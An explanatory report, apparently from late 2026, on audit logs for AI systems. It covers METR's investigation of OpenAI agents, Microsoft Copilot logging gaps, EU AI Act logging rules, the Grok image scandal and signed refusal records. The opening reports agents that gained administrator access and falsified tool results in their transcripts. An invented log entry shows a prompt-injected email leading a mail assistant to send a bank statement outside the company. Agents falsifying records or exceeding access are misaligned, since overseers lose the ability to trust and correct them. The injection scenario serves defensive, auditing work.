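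The agents had also tampered with the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified tool results. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. By then, the company says, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. Hashes stored out of the agents' reach would have exposed later edits, but not tool results that were already false when the software recorded them.

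The three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

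OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said its agents continued to compromise its own systems after that. The agreed questions did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had reached or whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

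METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR would also like investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to assess the developer's planned fixes, which could take weeks or months.

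## The Copilot audit-log gap: when a record leaves something out

METR could estimate how much was missing from OpenAI's transcripts because it had a second record to compare them with. A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot relies mainly on one record, the audit log that Microsoft keeps for it. In the summer of 2025, that log sometimes failed to show which file Copilot had used to answer a question.

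Zack Korman, who worked at the security-training company Pistachio, noticed the gap on 4 July 2025 while trying to produce log entries to test a new product. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents while the log showed no access to the file. This could happen by accident, or a user could cause it deliberately. The flaw didn't give anyone access to new files, but an employee about to join a competitor could read confidential files she already had access to without leaving a record for her employer to find.

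Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the status of his report still showed that Microsoft was trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. On 14 August it told him it did not plan to inform customers.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical", and did not give it a CVE number. It first said it issues these numbers only when customers have to act, but EchoLeak had received one two months earlier without requiring any action from them. When Korman pointed to Microsoft's published policy, the company cited the severity rating instead. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't have to act.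 Korman concedes that the refusal followed that policy, though he disagrees with it.

Customers need to know about the gap even if they have nothing to install. A hospital might have searched its log, found no record of Copilot reading a patient's file, and closed an investigation. It would need to know that Copilot could have read the file without leaving a record. Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log.

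Other people have confirmed parts of his account. Michael Bargury of Zenity had described the same problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, so it was at least a year old. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports a test after the fix, in which the records did list the files Copilot had reviewed. The test is good evidence that the fix worked, but it doesn't show how many earlier entries were incomplete. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports no specific harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because an investigator would normally look for evidence of harm in the same log that had the gaps.

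### An empty list

Microsoft creates an audit record for each exchange with Copilot. It includes the user, the time and a field called AccessedResources, which lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot used. Korman describes the log as empty, while Office 365 IT Pros describes an audit event without the file's name. Copilot probably recorded that an exchange had taken place but not which file it had read.

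No other entry in the audit log would have filled the gap. Microsoft logs a "FileAccessed" event when a user opens a file, but when Copilot reads the file for her, the access appears only in the record of the Copilot exchange. Korman thinks this is correct, because the user didn't open the file herself.

An empty list also doesn't look suspicious. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* gives two sample records. One lists a Word document that Copilot read. The other, from a conversation inside Word, has an empty list, although a different field names the document that was open. *MC720180*, a Microsoft notice to customers, says the list was empty for Copilot in meetings until March 2024, even though Copilot was answering from the meeting transcript. So an investigator who finds an empty list can't tell whether Copilot read nothing or the software failed to record what it read.

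### Missing entries in Copilot Studio

A few weeks after the Copilot fix, the monitoring company Datadog found a gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that four kinds of administrative action produced no log entry from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. The actions were changing an agent's authentication, changing the logging of its conversations, sharing the agent and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could have exposed an agent's data and turned off its conversation log without either change appearing in the audit log.

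Datadog found the gap by performing actions on a test agent, waiting 24 hours and comparing the log with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain. Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too, and by early October it had fixed the logging of all four events. But in November, Datadog found that two of them were missing from the log again. They were still appearing only some of the time when Knowles published her account in March 2026. Microsoft had told her a week earlier that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

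Korman and Datadog both found that information was missing by checking the log against what they had done. A deployer can do the same with a test account and a harmless file. The problem's return in Copilot Studio is a good reason to repeat such tests regularly, since a log may start omitting information within a month of passing a test.

### What an entry should contain

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that covers both technical events and human decisions. They imagine a bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model gave the advice, which instructions and settings were active, and who approved them. This information is often scattered across configuration files and email threads. Their log also records approvals and changes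 to settings, and uses shared identifiers to link them to the requests they affected.

Their basic format has fields for the time, the person or program that acted, the type of event, the model and the deployment. A general "details" field holds the rest. For a mail assistant, the details matter most. The following invented entry describes the bad version of the request to summarise unread mail:

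```
entry           48213
time            3 November 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:21
user            employee 1047, in the mail program
model           office-model 4.2, standing instructions v31
filters         input 2.8, injection 5.1, output 3.0
request         "summarise my unread mail"
context         emails 1-5: internal senders (5 hashes)
                email 6: outside sender (hash 9c41...)
tool calls      1. read unread mail
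                   result: 6 emails
                2. search mailbox for "bank statement"
                   result: 1 attachment (hash d2f8...)
                3. send mail to r.lane@example.net
                   with attachment d2f8...
                   result: delivered
filter results  input: passed
                injection, email 6: score 0.31,
                   threshold 0.50, passed
                output: passed
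approval        none requested
answer          summary of 6 emails (hash e07d...)
full text       restricted archive, item 48213
previous entry  hash 5b7f...
```

An investigator could see from this that the assistant sent an attachment nobody had asked it to send, and that one email in its context came from outside the company. She could also see that the injection filter ran but scored the email too low to block it. With the filter's version, she could later test the same email on the same filter.

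The recipient's address is just as important. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum fields in a draft internet standard for agents include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. An entry that recorded only "send mail" would look the same whether the statement went to the employee's accountant or to a thief.

Copilot's audit records include the model's name and version and flags for detected jailbreaks and injections. They identify the request and answer by number but omit the text, which is stored in separate compliance records in the user's mailbox. Microsoft's list of common fields doesn't include a filter's version. Microsoft keeps the audit records for 180 days by default, so an employer who becomes suspicious after seven months may find no audit records.

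Logging every step can take little space if the full text is stored elsewhere. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of 512 bytes per event. At that size, an agent run with a thousand recorded steps would produce about half a megabyte of logs, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, not counting the full text.

Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries where possible and restricting access to anything fuller, partly because employers could use detailed logs to monitor their staff. But a hash can only confirm that a copy of the stranger's email is genuine. If the company has deleted the text and nobody else has a copy, the investigator can't read the instruction that misled the assistant. Detailed records can also be a burden in lawsuits. Office 365 IT Pros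 relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that an opponent might demand every file Copilot consulted, however briefly.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even a full entry doesn't establish cause. Judging from the sample entry, the sixth email very likely caused the assistant to send the statement, but the entry records only what happened and in what order.

### Four ways a log can fail

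A log can fail to record an event, leave out part of an entry, or lose information later because someone changes or deletes an entry. For the mail assistant, the failures might look like this:

| Failure | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Event never recorded | The assistant sends the statement, but the log has no entry for it | The mail server's own log |
| Missing field | The entry shows a sent email but no recipient | The mail server's own log, or a check for blank fields |
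| Entry changed later | Someone replaces the recipient's address | An earlier copy or hash that the person couldn't alter |
| Entry deleted | Someone removes the entry | An earlier copy, or a break in the sequence of hashes |

In Copilot Studio, the administrative events were never recorded. The Copilot record existed but lacked a field, so an investigator trying to list everyone who had read a particular file would miss that access, as if it had never been recorded.

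Tamper-evident logs reveal changes and deletions made after a record is written. If Microsoft had hashed and signed every Copilot record as soon as the software wrote it, the gap would have remained, and the signatures might even have given an investigator more confidence in an empty list. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

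Records can go missing without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a log silently lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. This fault was in one system and is probably not typical, but a reader could not have detected the loss from the surviving entries.

*Hearsay* (2026) examined the records that several programming agents keep of their own work, and judged 33 of 395 to be misleading. Of those, 27 omitted at least one tool call, all from one program, SWE-agent. The study also altered 115 records after the agents' software had filed them. Comparing each with a copy of the original exposed every change, as it was certain to do, because any change makes the two copies differ.

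### Comparing two logs

The assistant's application, the file store, or both could log file access. The application can connect each file to the user's request and the model's answer, but a fault in the application can also affect its log. The file store can record that the assistant fetched a file even if the application doesn't, but it has no information about what the user asked.

*AgentSight* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for agents that run programs on a computer. Tools that monitor the agent's application miss actions outside it, while those that monitor the operating system detect these actions but lack the context to tell a harmless task from a malicious one.

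With both logs, an auditor can look for events that appear in only one. Zhao gives an invented example of an agent emailing a document to someone outside the firm. The agent's log lists a permission, the authorisation server's log shows that a person approved it three seconds before the email, and the mail server's log shows a delivery one second after the email, to the same recipient and with the same attachment hash. The auditor can be fairly confident about that email because the records come from three separate programs. For another email, the agent's log lacks the number that connects the records, and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour. Zhao classes that email's compliance as undecidable because the missing record might have contained an approval.

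Two logs can also help estimate how much is missing from both. Let $A$ be the file reads in the application's log and $F$ those in the file store's log. If the two logs miss events independently, the true number of reads is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{|A| \times |F|}{|A \cap F|},$$

where $A \cap F$ contains the reads that appear in both. Suppose the application recorded 950 reads, the file store recorded 980, and 931 appear in both. The estimate is 1,000. Together the logs contain 999 different reads, so about one is missing from both. If a single network fault made both logs miss the same events, however, the estimate would be too low.

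The file store also can't log a read that never reaches it. If an assistant answers from a search index or a saved copy of the file, the software that supplies the index or copy needs a log too. Someone also has to decide who the entries name as the reader. In *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Security and Governance AMA* (Gilbert, 2024), a Microsoft employee told a customer that Microsoft attributes Copilot's accesses to the user because Copilot acts on her behalf. That identifies the responsible person, but an investigator also needs to know whether she or Copilot opened the file.

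A second log makes a mistake by one program easier to find, but it offers less protection against a dishonest company that controls both logs. Microsoft runs Copilot, the file store and the audit log, so a customer who compares their records still has to trust Microsoft. A mail server run by the customer would be a more independent check on the bank statement, because the statement has to pass through that server to leave the company. The server wouldn't help if an employee read a confidential file in Copilot's chat window and remembered what it said.

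Such an employee can also look in the mailbox compliance records. After the 2025 fix, Office 365 IT Pros found that these records also listed the files Copilot had consulted. But Microsoft's software writes them too, and Microsoft controls how customers can read them. *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*, by Office 365 IT Pros, reports that a program for retrieving the records stopped working when Microsoft closed the route it used, though customers can still get the details of Copilot exchanges through a separate Microsoft interface.

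## The EU AI Act's logging rules: what the law asks for and what counts as evidence

Microsoft decided what to record in Copilot's audit log, how long to keep the entries and whether to tell customers about the gap. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation with stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, takes some of these decisions away from companies. Certain systems must be able to log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act doesn't require tamper-evident logs, and its logging rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

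### Which systems and which events

The logging rules cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, which according to National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An assistant that summarises mail wouldn't normally be high-risk, and neither would the programming agent that the GTG-1002 hackers used. But a tool that uses the same model to rank job applicants for an employer normally would be.

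The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to allow automatic logging throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes: recognising when it may endanger people or has changed substantially, helping its seller monitor it after the sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The article doesn't mention prompts, answers, tool calls or filter results.

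For a hiring tool, relevant events would presumably include a change of model, a sudden fall in the scores of older applicants, and a recruiter overruling a score. But companies have to decide this themselves, so two sellers of similar tools could draw up different lists and both comply. If Copilot had been a high-risk system, a regulator would have had to argue that the missing file names were relevant to one of the three purposes.

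The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as identifying people at a distance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The log must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. This minimum doesn't include the input when the system finds no match, so if police search for a suspect and the system misses him, an investigator may be unable to repeat the search from the log.

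Article 12 also concerns a system's ability to keep logs, so it doesn't guarantee that logs will exist. A deployer could switch logging off, although it would then struggle to meet its separate duty to monitor the system.

### Who keeps the logs, and who can demand them

The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name, even if another company runs the model inside it. A firm that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model is therefore the tool's provider, though "vendor" is a clearer word for that firm.

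*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires vendors to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and paragraph 6 of *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

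The six-month minimum is slightly longer than 180 days, the default for Copilot's audit records, so a company that relied on those records for a high-risk use would probably have to change the setting. Six months is still short for a dispute, since an applicant whom an employer rejects in January and who complains in August may find that the log has been deleted. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator could read in detail how a four-year-old hiring tool was supposed to work but might be unable to find out how it treated anyone in its first year.

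The words "under their control" could also leave a deployer with very little log data. If the hiring tool runs on the vendor's servers and the employer sees only a ranked list, the vendor may hold the only useful log. The vendor's instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs, but this doesn't help much if the product exports little log data.

A competent authority, usually a national regulator, can obtain the logs under a vendor's control by making a reasoned request, and must treat them as confidential, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities.

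These articles don't give the rejected applicant a right to see the log. The employer must tell her that it used a high-risk system to help decide about her. She can also ask for her personal data under data protection law, and that data may include some of the log entries.

Keeping a log doesn't show that anyone acted on it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. It recommends that they be able to show who reviews the system, what makes that person intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

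### New dates and an unfinished standard

The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days before that date. The new dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

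The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The delay matters for logging because Article 12 is so general. A vendor that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. Without such a standard, the vendor has to make its own case that it logs the right events.

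CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the draft European standard, published for comment in May 2026. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as a fall in performance, from changes outside it, such as new users. It also covers how to choose events to log, how to help deployers monitor a system, and what the instructions should include. The European draft refers to a separate international standard for much of the technical groundwork. Voting on a draft of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), closed in February 2026.

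In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one was still out for comment.

The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit certain duties under the Act, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where safety law for a product such as a medical device already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties.

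### No duty to make logs tamper-evident

Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require companies to hash or sign their logs, store a copy with an outsider, or have anyone verify the entries. The articles on documentation and cooperation with authorities don't either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but this doesn't cover a vendor that edits its own log, because the vendor is not an unauthorised third party.

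Some systems need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that assesses them against the Act. Approving a system's design doesn't confirm that its logs for a given day are complete. A regulator that requests the logs gets whatever the company recorded and kept. The Act allows fines for giving authorities false or misleading information, which may deter a dishonest company but don't help the regulator detect a changed entry.

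There is a reasonable case for not requiring tamper-evident logs. Tamper-evidence costs money and wouldn't have exposed the Copilot gap. A regulator worried mainly about honest mistakes would do better to require test entries and a second log. But a rejected applicant who suspects the employer of rewriting the log has good reason to want more than the employer's word. The draft European standard has a clause on log protection that could create a stronger expectation, although following the standard would be voluntary.

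Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of AI developers from 2028, even if no regulator suspects a problem. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a regulator can ask for a hiring tool's logs, but nobody has to read them routinely. An audit doesn't replace a good log, though, as the erased messages in METR's investigation showed.

### Reasons to keep less

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, limits what companies may put in a log. They may hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and they may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Data protection law continues to apply to personal data handled under the AI Act, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act.

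The AI Act's logging rule can be reconciled with the GDPR, which allows companies to process personal data when another law obliges them to. The Act's six-month retention requirement therefore gives the hiring tool's vendor a lawful reason to keep a log. It doesn't justify copying each applicant's full CV into the log if a score, a model version and a reference number would do. After six months, the vendor needs another reason to keep personal data. An existing complaint is a strong reason, much stronger than the mere possibility of a lawsuit.

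A tamper-evident log exposes every deletion, which makes it awkward to store data there that the company may have to delete. If the log holds only hashes of the text, as in the sample entry for the mail assistant, the company can erase the text without disturbing the sequence of entries. But a hash can still reveal personal data if someone can guess the original. For example, an employer with a list of 300 applicants' email addresses could hash them all and see which one matches the logged hash.

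Anthropic's no-retention agreements with some customers don't necessarily conflict with the AI Act. For example, a hospital supplier that builds a high-risk system on Claude under such an agreement is the system's provider under the Act, so it must keep the system's logs, while Anthropic may have no logging duty for that system. If the supplier also promised the hospital that it would delete all its logs immediately, that promise would conflict with Article 19, and the contract wouldn't release the supplier from its legal duty.

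### The court order to keep ChatGPT conversations

In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations and other output it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence that users had infringed copyright.

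That was a reasonable worry. Suppose users delete a third of their chats, and 3% of the deleted chats reproduce news articles, compared with 1% of the rest. An expert who examined only the surviving chats would estimate the rate at 1%, while the true rate across all chats would be about 1.7%.

The burden fell on a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused a few days later. The law firm Duane Morris explains in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the judge thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. OpenAI then appealed, calling the order an overreach, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

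The two sides negotiated an end to the preservation order. On 9 October 2025, the judge approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which ended the general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving output from certain accounts agreed on by the parties.

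So after the order ended, OpenAI may still have had to keep a chat that a user in Chicago deleted in June 2025, but it no longer had to keep the same chat from a user in Paris. In a 22 October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said the newspaper was still demanding that it keep a set of user data from April to September. The lawsuit continued, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists court orders from August and October 2026.

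The order came from a lawsuit, not from the AI Act, and courts can require a company to preserve evidence whatever its normal deletion schedule. Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage, since paying customers could move to a competitor whose retention promises a court hadn't overridden. The order didn't cover customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. Anyone worried about a future court order is therefore much safer if the provider never stores their data than if it only promises to delete it.

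### Do signed records do better in court?

Glacis, a company that sells signed records to healthcare organisations, argues that ordinary logs are poor evidence. It calls them "discoverable, editable, and subject to credibility attacks" and claims that cryptographically signed records are none of these things. It also presents Article 12 as part of a trend towards laws that require evidence third parties can verify.

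The account of Article 12 is wrong on the last point, since the article requires logging but not outside verification. The deadline Glacis gives, 2 August 2026, is also out of date, because the Omnibus has replaced it with the dates in 2027 and 2028. A hospital that bought signed records to meet the August deadline would have rushed unnecessarily, and may not have needed them for Article 12 at all.

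The claim about courts is only partly right. "Discoverable" means that the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see the record, and a signature doesn't prevent that. If a signed record shows that a hospital's filter never ran, the patient's lawyer can demand it just as she could demand an unsigned one. A company that holds its own key can also edit a signed record and sign the new version, so it matters a good deal whether an outsider has an earlier copy or a dated hash.

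US courts can admit an ordinary log without cryptography. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate a record from an electronic system with a written certificate instead of a live witness. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results, and the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge the certificate. The certificate establishes that the record came from the system, but the committee that drafted the rule noted that the other side can still object that the information is unreliable.

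Rule 902(14) deals with copies of data. An expert who copies a server's log can certify that the copy matches the original if the two have the same hash. The log doesn't need to have been signed, because she can compute both hashes on the day she makes the copy. A match doesn't show whether the log was changed before it was copied. If an employee altered the log at ten o'clock and the expert copied it at eleven, the hashes would still match.

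Even if a log is authenticated, a court may have to decide whether it is hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Rule 803(6) allows many routine business records as evidence, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Rule 803(7) also lets a party use the absence of an entry as evidence that something didn't happen, if the business regularly recorded that kind of event.

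This could have caused problems for anyone who relied on Copilot's audit log in 2025. For example, an employer could have offered an empty list of files as evidence that Copilot had read nothing, and the best reply would have been to cite Korman's finding.

EU law gives more weight to some kinds of cryptographic record than to others. Under the eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, a court can't reject an electronic time stamp merely because it is electronic or lacks "qualified" status. If the time stamp is qualified, meaning it comes from an officially approved and supervised company, courts presume that its date and time are accurate and that nobody has changed the data since, so a party who disputes this has to produce evidence against it.

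A 2024 amendment to eIDAS added a similar rule for electronic ledgers, which are ordered sequences of records. Courts presume that the records in a qualified ledger are intact and in the right chronological order. An approved company has to create and run a qualified ledger, so a vendor doesn't get the presumption simply by signing its own log.

Neither presumption covers whether an entry was accurate when it was logged, or whether every event was logged. Suppose the hiring tool gives an applicant 71 out of 100, but a fault makes the software log 17. A qualified time stamp added one second later would help the employer show that the log has contained 17 ever since, but not that the tool gave her 17. If the software failed to log the score, the entries in a qualified ledger could still be in the correct order.

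Glacis has a stronger case when the dispute is about later tampering. If the applicant accuses the employer of lowering her score after she complained, an outside time stamp from the day of the decision is strong evidence against the accusation. An employer with an ordinary log would have to rely on backups, access records or witnesses, which might convince a court but would be easier for her lawyer to challenge. Glacis cites no ruling in which a court rejected an ordinary log because it lacked a signature, so it is unclear how much this advantage matters in practice.

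## Signed records of refusals: the proposal that followed the Grok images of January 2026

Signed records are most useful when outsiders doubt what a company says about its own safeguards, as many did in January 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot with an account on the social network X. At the end of December, users began asking that account to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images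 of men, women and children, including more than 23,000 of children.

Musk said that xAI had programmed Grok to refuse illegal requests, according to Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* (2026). After X announced new curbs in mid-January, nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases, and in 29 of 43 about two weeks later. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so the results don't directly contradict Musk's statement about illegal requests. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where it produced no sexualised image. Sometimes it didn't answer, gave a general error message or drew somebody else, and the reporters couldn't always tell a refusal from a fault.

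Outsiders could count the public images on X, but not the requests Grok had refused or the images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. Regulators have more power but still depend on the company's records. Ofcom (2026), the UK's media regulator, sent X legally binding requests for information, and a company that answers them inaccurately can expect a fine. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. In October, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law.

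### One author's draft

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes that providers create a signed record when a model receives a request and another when it refuses or answers. Tokachi Kamimura, who works for the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, cites the Grok images as the reason for the proposal. An early version is dated 29 January 2026, when Grok was still in the news, and the current version, 04, is dated 24 October.

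The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. Kamimura discusses this one on an IETF working group's mailing list, but the IETF has not adopted it. Kamimura knows of no outside organisation that has implemented it, and of no court, regulator or auditor that has accepted the signed records it describes. VeritasChain has published a trial implementation of a related specification, but nobody has assessed it against the draft.

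### From a chain to a tree

The sample log entry for the mail assistant ended with the hash of the previous entry, which turns a list of entries into a hash chain. Let $H$ be the hash function, let $e_i$ be entry number $i$, and let $\|$ mean joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain's value after entry $i$ is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \| H(e_i)).$$

A change to entry 3 changes $h_3$, which changes $h_4$ and every later value. An auditor who copied $h_8$ last week can therefore recompute the chain and detect a change to any of the first eight entries. With SHA-256, a common hash function, she needs to keep only 32 bytes.

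However, a chain is a clumsy way to prove that a particular entry is in the log. To prove it for entry 3, the log's operator has to supply $h_2$ and the hash of every later entry. In a log of about a million entries, a proof needs half a million hashes on average, or nearly 17 megabytes.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. This one covers eight entries:

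```
                     r
             /               \
           c1                 c2
         /    \             /    \
       b1      b2         b3      b4
      /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
     a1  a2  a3  a4     a5  a6  a7  a8
```

The values $a_1$ to $a_8$ are the hashes of the eight entries. Every value above them is the hash of the two values below it, so $b_2 = H(a_3 \| a_4)$. The top value, $r$, is called the root, and it depends on every entry.

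Suppose a user has a copy of entry 3 and already knows the root. An inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is in the tree, consists here of $a_4$, $b_1$ and $c_2$. She calculates

$$a_3 = H(e_3), \quad b_2 = H(a_3 \| a_4), \quad c_1 = H(b_1 \| b_2), \quad r' = H(c_1 \| c_2),$$

and checks that $r'$ equals $r$. She doesn't have to see any other entry.

For example, let the "hash" of two numbers $x$ and $y$ be the last two digits of $3x + 7y$, and suppose $a_3 = 83$ and the root is 64. The operator supplies $a_4 = 30$, $b_1 = 65$ and $c_2 = 20$.

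- For $b_2$, $3 \times 83 + 7 \times 30 = 459$, which gives 59.
- For $c_1$, $3 \times 65 + 7 \times 59 = 608$, which gives 08.
- For the root, $3 \times 8 + 7 \times 20 = 164$, which gives 64, as it should.

If somebody changed $a_3$ in the entry to 84, the same steps would give 27. A forger could easily find other numbers that give 64, but nobody knows a practical way to do this for SHA-256.

In a log of eight entries, a proof needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

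The user also needs to know that the operator hasn't rewritten the log since she last looked. Suppose she kept the root from when the log had six entries, which was $r_6 = H(c_1 \| b_3)$. A consistency proof, which shows that a longer log extends a shorter one, consists here of $c_1$, $b_3$ and $b_4$. She checks two equations:

$$H(c_1 \| b_3) = r_6, \qquad H(c_1 \| H(b_3 \| b_4)) = r.$$

If both equations hold, the operator has only added entries after the first six, which are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had changed or removed entry 2, no values would satisfy both equations unless someone had broken the hash function.

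A receipt combines an inclusion proof with the operator's signature on the root. Anyone who has the entry, the receipt and the operator's public key can check the receipt years later without contacting the operator. If the operator has since deleted the entry, the receipt is evidence that it was once in the log.

### Certificates, software and refusals

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach of Rice University used such trees for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assumed that whoever ran the log might be dishonest and that auditors would keep demanding proofs. They calculated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, while their prototype needed three kilobytes.

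Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013, applied the idea to the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and others. Certificate companies now submit their certificates to public logs, and a bank can watch those logs for certificates it didn't request.

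Certificate logging works well because major browsers such as Chrome reject most certificates without evidence of logging. A forger who keeps a false certificate out of the logs can do little with it. Nothing similar forces a provider to log a request for an image, since an altered photograph looks the same on X whether or not the request was logged.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from certificates to signed statements in general. The IETF published this architecture, known as SCITT ("Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust"), in June as RFC 9943. Bortzmeyer (2026) explains in *RFC 9943* that one motive was a kind of attack in which somebody slips malicious code into a program before the customer installs it. Under SCITT, a software maker can sign a statement about its product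 and register it with a transparency service, which runs the log and returns a receipt.

Kamimura uses this machinery unchanged, with the AI system in the software maker's place. The draft adds a list of what the statements should contain and rules for matching them up. It doesn't decide what a model should refuse, and it covers only requests to generate content, so a mail assistant's refusal to send a bank statement would fall outside it. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes a separate format for recording actions that agents refuse.

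### Attempts and outcomes

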